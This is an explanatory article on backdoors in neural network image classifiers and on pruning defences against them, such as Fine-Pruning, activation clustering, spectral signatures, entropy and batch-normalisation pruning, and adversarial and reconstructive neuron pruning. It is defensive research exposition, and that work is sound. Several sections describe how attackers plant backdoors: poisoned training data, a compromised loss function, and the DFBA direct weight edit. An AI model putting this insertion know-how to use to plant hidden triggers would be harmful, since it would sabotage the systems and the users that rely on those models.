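# Data-dependent and data-free pruning defences against neural network backdoors

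## What is a neural network backdoor, and what can a defender use to remove it?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that someone put there on purpose. The network classifies ordinary inputs about as well as a clean one, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an answer that the attacker chose in advance. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard illustration in *BadNets*. They trained a detector that recognised American traffic signs nearly as well as a clean one (89.3% average accuracy against 90.0%), but that labelled 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when a yellow square the size of a Post-it note appeared on them. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

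Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that cause errors by exploiting weaknesses nobody planted in the network. Backdoors are also narrower than data poisoning. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, use the word for attacks that combine tampering during training with a trigger at test time. Other poisoning attacks need no access to inputs once the model is in use.

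Pruning defences are meant to disable a backdoor by deleting the parts of the network that carry it. The method for choosing those parts depends on what the defender has available.

### The parts of a network that pruning acts on

A classifier is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by a set of weights, adds a bias, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function φ:

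aᵢ = φ(Wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

The outputs aᵢ are the layer's activations. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron that outputs zero contributes nothing to the next layer, and researchers call it dormant for that input.

Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers. In these layers, a small block of weights called a filter slides across the image and produces a map of where its pattern occurs. This map is called a channel, and backdoor researchers also call it a neuron. A defender prunes a channel by setting its filter's weights to zero.

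Many of these networks place batch normalisation between the convolution and the ReLU. For each channel it computes

y = γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where z is the convolution's output, μ and σ² are a mean and a variance, γ and β are a learned scale and shift, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of images. The network also keeps running averages of them and uses these stored values as constants once training ends. Since the whole step is then linear, a defender can fold it into the convolution's weights, as Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, do. The stored averages are also a small summary of the training data, including any poisoned inputs it contained.

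Pruning can succeed only if the backdoor depends on some channels much more than on others. Zheng, Tang and colleagues made this condition precise in a second paper, *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022). They take the network's loss on triggered images with their true labels, prune one neuron, and measure how far the loss falls. If it falls by more than a set threshold, they count the neuron as a backdoor neuron. They assume that at least one such neuron exists, and present this assumption as a prerequisite for every pruning defence. A defender cannot compute the fall in loss, because doing so requires the trigger. Pruning methods can be understood as different ways of estimating it without the trigger.

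### How a backdoor gets in

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. An attacker who can contribute to the training set adds the trigger to some images and changes their labels to the target class. Ordinary training then teaches the network to associate the trigger with that class, because doing so lowers the loss on those images. The altered share of the training set, called the poisoning rate, can be small. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With a three-by-three-pixel patch as the trigger, the backdoor worked every time.

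Anyone who inspects the data may notice a changed label, such as a lorry labelled as a bird. Clean-label attacks avoid this by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. But the network can then learn to recognise birds by their natural features and ignore the trigger. The label-consistent attack therefore distorts the poisoned images slightly, so that these features are harder to use than the trigger.

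An attacker who controls the training process has more freedom. This happens when a company outsources training, downloads a finished model, or runs someone else's code. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020), the attacker compromises only the code that computes the loss. The attacker cannot modify the training data or access the resulting model, but the compromised code creates poisoned inputs during training. An attacker who controls training can also add their own objectives. For example, the Wasserstein attack described in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) trains a second model to produce triggers while keeping the victim model's internal features for poisoned inputs close to those for natural inputs.

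An attacker can also insert a backdoor by editing the weights directly, without any training. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who downloads a public classifier, alters it and shares it again. The attack, DFBA, selects one neuron in each layer except the output layer. It modifies the first neuron so that the trigger activates it and a clean image almost never does, sets the later neurons to amplify that signal, and adjusts the output weights so that the signal raises the target class's score and lowers the others. "Data-free" in the title refers to the attacker, who needs no images, and not to what a defence requires.

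A backdoor can also be built into the network's architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that retraining from freshly initialised weights on a different dataset removed a BadNets backdoor and a hand-edited one, but not an architectural one. Pruning defences target backdoors in the weights, where all the other insertion methods put them.

### The main types of attack

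The table groups the attacks repeatedly used to test pruning. Its descriptions come mainly from Xu and colleagues and from a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*.

| Type | Examples | What the trigger is | Usual route in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | BadNets | The same small pattern in the same place on every image | Poisoned data, labels changed |
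| Blended image | Blend | A second picture, or noise, mixed faintly into the whole image | Poisoned data, labels changed |
| Input-specific | WaNet, input-aware, SSBA | A slight geometric warp (WaNet), or a pattern generated separately for each image | Control of training (WaNet, input-aware) or poisoned data (SSBA) |
| Clean-label | Label-consistent, SIG, Narcissus | A patch on distorted images, a faint image-sized signal, or a perturbation optimised on a substitute model | Poisoned data, labels kept |
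| Feature-matching | Adaptive-Blend | A blended picture, with variations in training and a stronger version in use | Poisoned data, with some triggered images keeping their correct labels |
| Direct weight edit | DFBA | A pattern optimised to activate one chosen neuron | Edited weights |

Triggers vary widely in visibility. The Blend attack computes roughly (1 − α) × image + α × pattern, and Xu and colleagues set α to 0.2. *A Robust Attack* (2025) used a strength of only 0.03 for SIG. Some triggers are also input-specific, so a defence that searches for one reusable pattern may have nothing to find.

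Without a defence, almost all of these attacks work. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common image network, Xu and colleagues recorded success rates from 97.1% (input-aware) to 100% (BadNets, Blend, label-consistent and DFBA). Clean accuracy was 89.0% for DFBA and between 92.7% and 94.4% for the other listed attacks they tested.

Attacks also differ in which class they make the network predict for triggered inputs. In an all-to-one attack, every triggered image is assigned to a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the predicted class depends on the true one, and is usually the next class in order. With C classes numbered from zero, a triggered image of class y is classified as (y + 1) mod C, so with ten digit classes a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. The network must recognise the true class to give the shifted label, so its ordinary accuracy should limit the success of an all-to-all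 attack. The results in Zheng and colleagues' Lipschitzness paper are consistent with this. Their all-to-all BadNets model had 94.6% clean accuracy and a 93.9% attack success rate, while the all-to-one version had a 100% attack success rate.

A defence that looks for one suspicious class suits all-to-one attacks. Xu and colleagues list several detectors that do not support all-to-all attacks, but they list all four of the pruning defences they tested as applicable to both kinds.

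### Two numbers, and why one is not enough

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of poisoned inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 in each of ten classes, and the target class is "bird". If the network classifies 940 of them correctly, its clean accuracy is 94%. The tester then adds the trigger to the 900 images that do not show birds. If the network labels 891 of these as birds, the attack success rate is 99%. If the pruned network classifies 920 clean images correctly and labels 27 triggered images as birds, clean accuracy has fallen to 92% and the attack success rate to 3%, which most people would consider a good repair.

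The tester leaves out the real birds because a network without a backdoor would also label them as birds. Zheng and colleagues likewise exclude images from the target class, but Abbasi and colleagues define attack success over the whole test distribution. In the example, including the birds would raise the 3% to about 12%, because about 92 correctly recognised birds would count as successful attacks. Small differences in attack success between papers may therefore come from the definition.

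Accuracy on clean inputs alone cannot reveal a backdoor. Gu and colleagues trained 90 handwritten-digit classifiers, each with a backdoor that made it label one digit as another, and none had an error rate on clean images more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the network trained without a backdoor. A customer who checks only that a model meets a target accuracy would have accepted them.

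Attack success alone is also misleading, because it can be low even when the network is useless. A defender who prunes every channel leaves a network that gives the same answer to every image. If that answer is "cat", attack success falls to zero, but clean accuracy in the example would be only 10%. A low attack success rate also doesn't mean that triggered images get their correct labels again, since a triggered lorry classified as a frog counts as a failed attack.

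### What the defender may hold

Some defenders have the poisoned training set. They may have collected images from the web and trained the network themselves, without knowing which images an attacker altered. They can run the whole set through the network and look for images that produce unusual responses. They can also retrain the network after removing the suspicious images.

More often in this literature, the defender receives a finished model and has a small set of clean inputs. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the methods operate after training. They describe a trusted set of clean inputs as a standard assumption. Zheng and colleagues, in their Lipschitzness paper, allowed the competing defences 500 clean images on CIFAR-10, or 1% of the training set, and 1,000 on the larger Tiny ImageNet. Xu and colleagues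 also gave most defences 1%, but gave two methods their default of 5%, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. Differences in the defences' results can therefore partly reflect how much clean data each one received.

The defender may also have only the model. Cao and colleagues point out that a provider may withhold private training data, such as photographs of faces. A user could try to collect similar images, but would have to make sure that they match the task and that nobody has tampered with them.

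### Data-dependent and data-free defences

A data-dependent defence needs real inputs, clean or poisoned, to choose what to prune. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), for example, removes neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. A data-free defence chooses what to prune using the model's parameters or artificial inputs that the defender can generate without a dataset. The clearest example is Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning, which scores each channel from its weights.

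Defences that feed random noise through the network are a borderline case, because mechanically they can look just like data-dependent methods. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024) shows how similar the two can be. Its defence makes a backdoored model unlearn, which means training it until its performance breaks down, and tracks which neurons' weights change most. In the first few steps, unlearning on noise reduced both clean accuracy and attack success, while unlearning on clean images reduced only clean accuracy. After more steps, both led to low clean accuracy and high attack success. Noise-based methods still count as data-free, because the distinction depends on what the defender must possess, and anyone can generate noise.

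Batch-normalisation statistics are computed from training images, but they are stored in the model file, so a defender can read them without having any images. *Batch Normalization Tells You Which Filter is Important* (2021), a paper on shrinking ordinary networks, uses batch-normalisation parameters to estimate how a channel's activations are distributed and ranks the filters without data. A backdoor defence that did the same would be data-free. The method in the pre-activation paper by Zheng and colleagues also reads stored statistics, but it is data-dependent because it compares them with statistics measured on clean images and prunes channels where the mismatch is large.

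Whether a defence is data-dependent depends only on how the defender chooses what to prune. Measuring clean accuracy afterwards and ordinary fine-tuning both require real inputs whichever pruning method is used, so they do not affect this classification. But a defender who tries several pruning thresholds and keeps the one with the best clean accuracy is using real inputs to choose which channels to remove. This makes the defence data-dependent, even if it scores channels from the weights alone.

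## How do recorded activations reveal a backdoor?

One way to look for a backdoor is to record each neuron's output on clean and triggered images and compare them. Gu and colleagues averaged the activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign detector over clean images, then over triggered images, and took the difference. Three groups of neurons fired only when the trigger was present, and the trigger didn't affect the others. In their digit classifier, they also found first-layer filters dedicated to the trigger. The traffic-sign detectors had no such filters, perhaps because signs appear at many sizes and angles, and the network has to build up its trigger detector over several layers.

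A neuron could respond to the trigger without helping to cause the wrong answer. Gu and colleagues tested for this by multiplying the weights that feed the three groups by a constant and then retraining the detector's final layers on Swedish signs. Without the multiplication, the new network classified 61.6% of triggered signs correctly. With a factor of 20, it classified 45.1% correctly, while clean accuracy fell much less, from 74.9% to 68.3%. The backdoor became more effective when these neurons were strengthened, so they probably helped cause the errors.

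A defender usually has no triggered images, so they cannot compare the network's activations on triggered and clean inputs. With clean images alone, they can still find the neurons whose activations stay low on them.

### Pruning the neurons that clean inputs leave dormant

*Fine-Pruning* uses recorded activations to defend against backdoors. The defender runs clean validation images through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. They prune the neuron with the lowest average, measure clean accuracy, prune the next lowest, and continue until accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount. The method prunes only this layer because later layers encode features more sparsely than earlier ones, and pruning them has a larger effect on the network's behaviour.

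In the experiments, pruning went through roughly three phases. The defender first removed neurons that were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs, which changed nothing. Next, the defender removed neurons that only triggered inputs activated, and attack success fell sharply while clean accuracy stayed steady. Finally, the defender removed neurons that clean inputs activated, and clean accuracy began to fall.

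The defender sees only clean accuracy, which stays nearly flat through the first two phases, so they can't tell when the backdoor fails. They therefore keep pruning until accuracy drops, hoping that the backdoor neurons are already gone by then. In the three networks tested, attack success collapsed only after the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, so stopping at half would have done almost nothing to prevent the attack.

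The test networks recognised faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. Their triggers were, respectively, a particular pair of sunglasses, a noise pattern added to the recording, and a Post-it note. Pruning stopped at a 4% loss in clean accuracy, by which point it had cut attack success from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

The traffic-sign figure does not measure the same thing as the other two. That attack was untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as a success, and *Fine-Pruning* computes its success rate as

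1 − (accuracy on triggered inputs ÷ accuracy on clean inputs)

A value of 35% therefore means the pruned detector was 65% as accurate on triggered signs as on clean ones. Some of the remaining errors could come from the sticker covering part of the sign.

Fine-tuning on clean data without pruning can leave dormant neurons unchanged. A ReLU neuron has output a = max(0, w·x + b). Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. If w·x + b is negative for every clean input, a small change in w leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is zero. The weights leading out of the neuron don't change either, because their gradients are proportional to a. After fine-tuning, the neuron can still activate when the trigger appears.

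The speech model fits this account. Fine-tuning alone reduced attack success from 77% to 43.5%, while pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced it to 2% and lowered clean accuracy from 99.0% to 98.8%. On the traffic-sign model, attack success was 92.1% after fine-tuning alone and 28.8% after the combination. But on the face model, fine-tuning alone reduced attack success to 0%, which would be surprising if the backdoor neurons had been completely dormant. Neurons with a low average activation may still fire on a few clean images, which would allow fine-tuning to update them. Fine-tuning also changes the other neurons, which may then outweigh the backdoor.

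Low activation on clean data is an indirect sign of a backdoor, and many harmless neurons share it. This sign also disappears if an attacker trains the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs use. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) took nearly the opposite approach and pruned according to the largest activation values. It compared several measures of activation size on clean images with and without the trigger, and the maximum, or ℓ∞ norm, differed most. However, the paper chose its pruning threshold by balancing clean accuracy against attack success, which a defender cannot measure without knowing the trigger. When Zheng and colleagues tested this rule in their pre-activation paper, attack success stayed above 88% for six of seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

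### Sorting the training images

Fine-Pruning needs clean images that the defender trusts. A defender who holds the poisoned training set may have no such images, but the set does contain examples of the trigger among its other images. Two methods from 2018 use activations to find these examples. They flag training images rather than neurons, so they are not pruning defences, but later pruning methods use the same idea, that poisoned inputs produce a detectable statistical pattern in the network's activations.

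*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced activation clustering, which is based on the observation that a network can give two images the same label for different reasons. It labels an ordinary speed-limit sign as a speed limit because it detects the features of speed-limit signs, but gives a poisoned stop sign the same label because it detects a stop sign and a sticker. The activations in the last hidden layer should reflect this difference.

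The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, runs the same data through it, and records the last hidden layer's activations for each image. For each class separately, they compress the activations to about ten numbers per image with independent component analysis, then split the images into two groups with k-means. This algorithm repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and updates the centres until the groups stop changing.

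In a handwritten-digit set with 10% poisoned data, clustering the activations separated poisoned from legitimate images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels achieved only 58.6%, so the separation depended mostly on features the network had learned. Detection was perfect on traffic signs and on film reviews, where the trigger was a signature at the end of the text. Chen and colleagues then tried to confuse the method by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoning it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The clustering could easily have split this class by digit, but accuracy stayed at 99.9%. They suggest this is because the network had to learn to tell the poisoned images' original class from the target class, but never had to learn the differences between digits that share a label.

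K-means always returns two groups, even for a class with no poisoned images, so the defender still has to decide whether either group is suspicious. Chen and colleagues tested three ways of doing this:

- **Retraining without the group.** The defender trains a new network on the remaining data and asks it to classify the removed images. Legitimate images mostly get their given label, and poisoned ones mostly get their original class. The score is the number classified as their given label divided by the number classified as the most common other class. It was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.54 for clean ones.
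- **Comparing sizes.** Poisoned classes split into a large group and a small one, while clean classes split more evenly. The least even clean split was 70 to 30.
- **Measuring the fit.** The silhouette score measures how well two groups describe the data. Clean classes scored up to 0.11, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09, so no single threshold separated them all.

Retraining was the most reliable check but took the most computation. Comparing the sizes of the groups is easy, but the cut-off is difficult to choose. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which applies the method to medical images, flags the smaller group only if it holds at most 35% of the class. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the smaller group was within that limit in two of the clean digit classes.

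Once the defender has found the poisoned images, they can delete them and retrain from scratch. Chen and colleagues found it quicker to restore the images' original labels and continue training. On a digit model trained with 33% poisoned data, this converged in 14 epochs (passes through the relabelled images), while retraining from scratch took 80 epochs on the full dataset. Relabelling and further training cut the error rate on a mix of clean and poisoned data from over 31% in every class to at most 1.6%.

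Most of these experiments used easy datasets and conspicuous triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the groups separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues' explanation also assumes that poisoned images come from a different class, which is false for clean-label attacks.

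The spectral-signature method drops the clustering and ranks the images in each class by how far they lie along one direction. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, take each image's vector of activations R(xᵢ) from a late layer and subtract the class average R̂. They find the direction v along which the resulting vectors vary most, known as the top singular vector, and give each image the score

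τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

If the defender believes that at most ε images are poisoned, they remove the 1.5ε highest-scoring images from every class and retrain from scratch.

The reason this can work is that a poisoned subgroup adds variance in a particular direction. Suppose a fraction ε of a class is poisoned, and let Δ be the difference between the average clean and average poisoned vectors. The covariance matrix of the whole class, which describes how much its vectors vary in each direction, is

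Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds variance only along Δ. If it is large enough, v points roughly along Δ and the poisoned images end up at one extreme. Tran and colleagues prove that this separation succeeds when ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. This guarantee requires the two averages to be at least about 7.7σ apart when 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 24.5σ apart when 1% is. The method can succeed with smaller gaps, but the formula shows why a small number of poisoned images is harder to find.

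Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The triggers were a single coloured pixel or a small X or L shape. In their main results, one round of removal usually left fewer than ten poisoned images. After retraining, attack success was within one percentage point of the rate at which a clean network made the same mistake. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%, even though the rule discards many clean images. With ε set to 500 and ten classes, it removes 7,500 images, at least 7,000 of which are clean.

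The worst run left 57 of 250 poisoned images in place. The network in that run had not learned the backdoor well, with attack success of only 74.2% before the defence. Runs with stronger backdoors generally left fewer poisoned images. This suggests that the method depends on how strongly the network relies on the trigger, which would also explain why it failed when Tran and colleagues applied it directly to pixels. After retraining on data that still included those 57 images, attack success was 2%, so a defender may not need to find every poisoned image.

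Researchers still use the method outside image recognition. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

### Testing one neuron at a time

The trace these methods look for comes from the backdoor, not just from the trigger's appearance. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) compared ResNet-18 activations near the output for clean and triggered images. The two distributions were far apart in backdoored networks but close in a network without a backdoor.

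Both filtering methods treat a whole layer's activations as one vector and then discard images. Zheng and colleagues instead examined each neuron in each layer separately. They used pre-activations, a neuron's values before the ReLU, because the ReLU hides the negative part of the distribution. In most neurons, clean and poisoned images produced nearly the same bell-shaped distribution, but in backdoor neurons they produced two separate humps, one for each kind of image.

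They model a neuron's pre-activations over a training set with poisoning rate ρ as a mixture of two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions:

(1 − ρ) N(μ, σ²) + ρ N(μ̂, σ̂²)

The first term describes clean images and the second poisoned ones. The two terms have almost the same mean and variance in an ordinary neuron, but their means are far apart in a backdoor neuron. Zheng and colleagues base this assumption on observation, and say that their methods work only when it holds. They derive two tests from it, for defenders with different data.

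A defender with the poisoned training set can use entropy-based pruning. Differential entropy, h = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz, measures how spread out a distribution p is. Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. The defender trains a network on the poisoned data, records each neuron's pre-activations over the whole set, and rescales them to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. An ordinary neuron should then have an entropy close to the Gaussian maximum of about 1.42. A neuron whose values form two humps, one for clean images and one for poisoned ones, should have a lower entropy. For example, if clean images give values around 0 and poisoned ones give values around 10, both with a standard deviation of 1, and 10% of the images are poisoned, the neuron's entropy after rescaling is about 0.59.

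The test uses only the shape of the combined distribution, so the defender does not need to know which images are poisoned. The defender computes the mean and standard deviation of the entropies in each layer and prunes neurons whose entropy is more than u standard deviations below the mean. Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 on CIFAR-10 and u = 4 on Tiny ImageNet.

A defender with a finished model and a few clean images can never observe the second hump. But if the training data contained poisoned images, the stored batch-normalisation statistics reflect both humps. Batch-normalisation-based pruning measures their mismatch with clean-data statistics using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For a neuron with clean mean μ and standard deviation σ, and stored mean μ̃ and standard deviation σ̃, the formula for two Gaussians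 is

D_KL = log(σ̃/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²)/(2σ̃²) − ½

The divergence is zero if the stored and measured values agree. In the example above, the clean mean is 0 and variance 1, while the stored mean is 1 and variance 10, which gives a divergence of about 0.75. With only 1% of the images poisoned, it would be about 0.10. Lightly poisoned models are therefore harder to diagnose this way, even if the backdoor works just as well. The pruning rule mirrors the one for entropy. The defender removes neurons whose divergence is more than u standard deviations above their layer's mean.

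Zheng and colleagues tested both methods on ResNet-18 with a 10% poisoning rate. The attacks included Refool, which uses a faint reflection as the trigger. The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 as a percentage.

| Attack | No defence | Entropy-based pruning | Batch-normalisation-based pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 100.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 93.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
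| Label-consistent | 98.8 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| WaNet | 99.7 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Blend | 99.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Refool | 98.4 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| Input-aware | 97.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every case. Attack success fell below 1% for only four of the seven attacks with the entropy test and two with the batch-normalisation test, although Zheng and colleagues write that both methods bring it below 1%. The remaining rates were still low. On Tiny ImageNet, both methods cut attack success to 1.6% or less for every attack except Refool, which still succeeded 17.1% of the time after entropy-based pruning and 23.8% after batch-normalisation-based pruning. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this is because Refool's clean and poisoned distributions lie closer together.

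The batch-normalisation test needs little data. Zheng and colleagues gave it 500 clean images on CIFAR-10, but found that ten were enough against BadNets, Blend and the label-consistent attack. Defending against Refool took more. The test took 0.39 seconds on 500 images, compared with 14.59 seconds for Fine-Pruning, because it runs the images through the network only once and involves no retraining. It relies on the stored statistics accurately reflecting training on poisoned data, and Zheng and colleagues did not test attacks that edit the weights directly.

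It is less certain how cleanly the divergence separates backdoor neurons from the rest. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) object that Zheng and colleagues illustrate the mismatch for a single filter and do not show how the scores are distributed across all layers. Zheng and colleagues report in an appendix that their scores correlate with how much each neuron contributes to the backdoor, and their pruning results make it unlikely that the filter was an exception. But good pruning results show only that the defender removed enough of the backdoor neurons, because a network with many spare neurons can also lose some harmless ones with little effect on accuracy.

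## How do methods that optimise on clean data find backdoor neurons?

A defender can look for backdoor neurons by changing the network and measuring how its loss on clean images responds. If a small change to a neuron's weights makes the network label clean images as the target class, that neuron probably belongs to the backdoor. Recording activations on clean images is less informative because it can't show whether a silent neuron belongs to a backdoor or is unused.

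Several defences make such changes by optimisation, adjusting the network step by step to raise or lower its clean loss. Most also learn a mask, which has one number for each neuron that multiplies the neuron's weights. A value of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and a value of 0 prunes it. A defender can learn a mask from few images because a network has far fewer neurons than weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons.

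### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, so that its output becomes

h = φ((1 + δ) w·x + (1 + ξ) b)

where x is the output of the layer below. They then search for the values of δ and ξ, across all n neurons at once, that most increase the loss L on clean images:

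max over δ, ξ ∈ [−ε, ε]ⁿ of L((1 + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

The budget ε limits the size of each change, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's factor. The search resembles constructing an adversarial example, except that it alters the network instead of the image.

Wu and Wang ran this search on three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10: one clean, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an input-aware backdoor. With the same perturbation budget, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one, and most of their errors were predictions of the target class, even though no image carried a trigger. The BadNets attack had also enlarged the target class to 7,250 training images, against 4,750 in each other class. This imbalance probably did not cause the errors, because a clean network trained on an equally unbalanced dataset was about as resistant to the perturbations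 as the ordinary clean network.

The drift makes sense if the perturbations switch on dormant backdoor neurons. Suppose a clean image gives w·x = 1 and the bias is −1.2. Their sum is negative, so a ReLU neuron outputs zero. With ε = 0.4, the search can raise the first term to 1.4 and shrink the bias to −0.72, so the neuron outputs 0.68. An inactive neuron has zero gradient, which could leave the search stuck, but Wu and Wang start from random perturbations, which may already have switched the neuron on.

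To decide what to prune, the defender learns a mask m with one value per neuron:

min over m ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ of [ α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ ∈ [−ε, ε]ⁿ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

The first term is the masked network's ordinary loss on clean images, which discourages the mask from removing useful neurons. The second is its loss under the worst perturbation within the budget. Lowering the mask value of a neuron that is vulnerable to perturbation reduces this loss. The constant α, which Wu and Wang set to 0.2, balances the two terms. They alternate between updating the perturbations and the mask for 2,000 rounds, then prune every neuron with a mask value below 0.2. The remaining neurons keep their original weights, with no fine-tuning afterwards.

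In a network with batch normalisation, multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by the same factor doesn't change the output, because the normalisation step divides that factor out. Wu and Wang therefore apply the perturbations and the mask to the batch-normalisation scale γ and shift β instead.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, 500 clean images and six attacks, Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced attack success by 96.4 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by 1.5. Fine-Pruning reduced them by 76.3 and 2.0 points. It did especially badly against Blend, leaving attack success at 65.4%, compared with 0.5% for Adversarial Neuron Pruning. Fine-tuning alone with a high learning rate removed backdoors nearly as well, reducing attack success by 94.6 points, but it lowered clean accuracy by 7.0 points.

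The perturbations are essential to this result. When Wu and Wang set α to 1, which removes the second term, no mask value came close to zero and attack success stayed high throughout the optimisation. But a more thorough search for perturbations can make the defence worse. Against Blend with ε = 0.4, attack success was 0.5% with one search step per round and 31.3% with ten. Wu and Wang suggest that a large ε makes many harmless neurons sensitive too, so a stronger search flags too many neurons. With ε = 0.1, however, attack success fell from 65.2% with one step to 0.9% with ten.

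Since a defender can't measure attack success, Wu and Wang propose tuning these settings on a network the defender has backdoored with a known attack. They found that BadNets, Blend and the label-consistent attack responded similarly to changes in α. The settings transfer less well between architectures. On MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones, the optimisation failed to converge until they halved ε to 0.2.

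Adversarial weight masking, which Chai and Chen introduced in 2022, keeps the min-max structure but perturbs the input images instead of the neurons (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*). Its soft mask can weaken a weight without deleting it. *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Zakeri-Nasrabadi, 2023) describes the method as reducing the weights linked to triggers while emphasising robust features. The mask weakens weights according to how much they help perturbed images cause errors. The defender needs clean images both to perturb and to keep the masked network accurate.

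### Making the network unlearn

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that stresses the whole network much more severely. The defender first adjusts every weight to raise the loss on clean images until accuracy falls to the level of guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. This unlearning damages the features that the network uses for clean images but leaves the backdoor largely intact. The network then tends to assign the target class to every clean image.

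The defender then freezes the unlearned weights θ̂ and tries to recover clean accuracy with a mask that has only one value per filter:

min over m ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ of L(m ⊙ θ̂)

The defender prunes filters with mask values near zero from the original network, since these are the suspected backdoor filters. The unlearning and the recovery both require clean images. The defender also uses these images to decide how many filters to prune, stopping when the loss in accuracy becomes unacceptable.

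Li and colleagues argue that a mask is too coarse to restore every damaged weight, so the recovery has to reuse backdoor neurons to make up for lost clean features, which lowers their mask values. It isn't obvious why reuse would have this effect. A simpler explanation may be that the unlearned network classifies clean images as the target class and the mask can only weaken filters. The easiest way to reduce the loss would then be to weaken the filters that favour that class.

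The experiments show that both the unlearning and the coarse recovery matter. Recovery without unlearning did not reduce attack success. When both steps adjusted individual weights, or both adjusted whole filters, the backdoor features hardly changed.

Using 500 clean images, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning reduced the average success rate of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.3% to 5.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%. Against BadNets it pruned only 41 neurons, while Adversarial Neuron Pruning pruned 94. The two methods differed most on a feature-collision attack, which trains the backdoor to produce internal features close to those of clean images. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left attack success at 74.8%, while Reconstructive Neuron Pruning cut it to 1.8%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method performs poorly when the attacker poisons 1% of the training data or less,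 and that it loses too much accuracy on lightweight networks such as EfficientNet.

Lin and colleagues also unlearn on clean images, but omit the mask-based recovery and measure how far each neuron's weights move. A neuron's weight change is

NWC = Σᵢ |θᵢ(unlearned) − θᵢ(original)|

where the sum runs over the neuron's weights. In four backdoored networks, they compared unlearning on clean images with unlearning on triggered images. Neurons that changed a lot in one case tended to change a lot in the other. A defender can therefore use clean images to approximate a ranking that would otherwise require the trigger. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* measures the same quantity with random noise.

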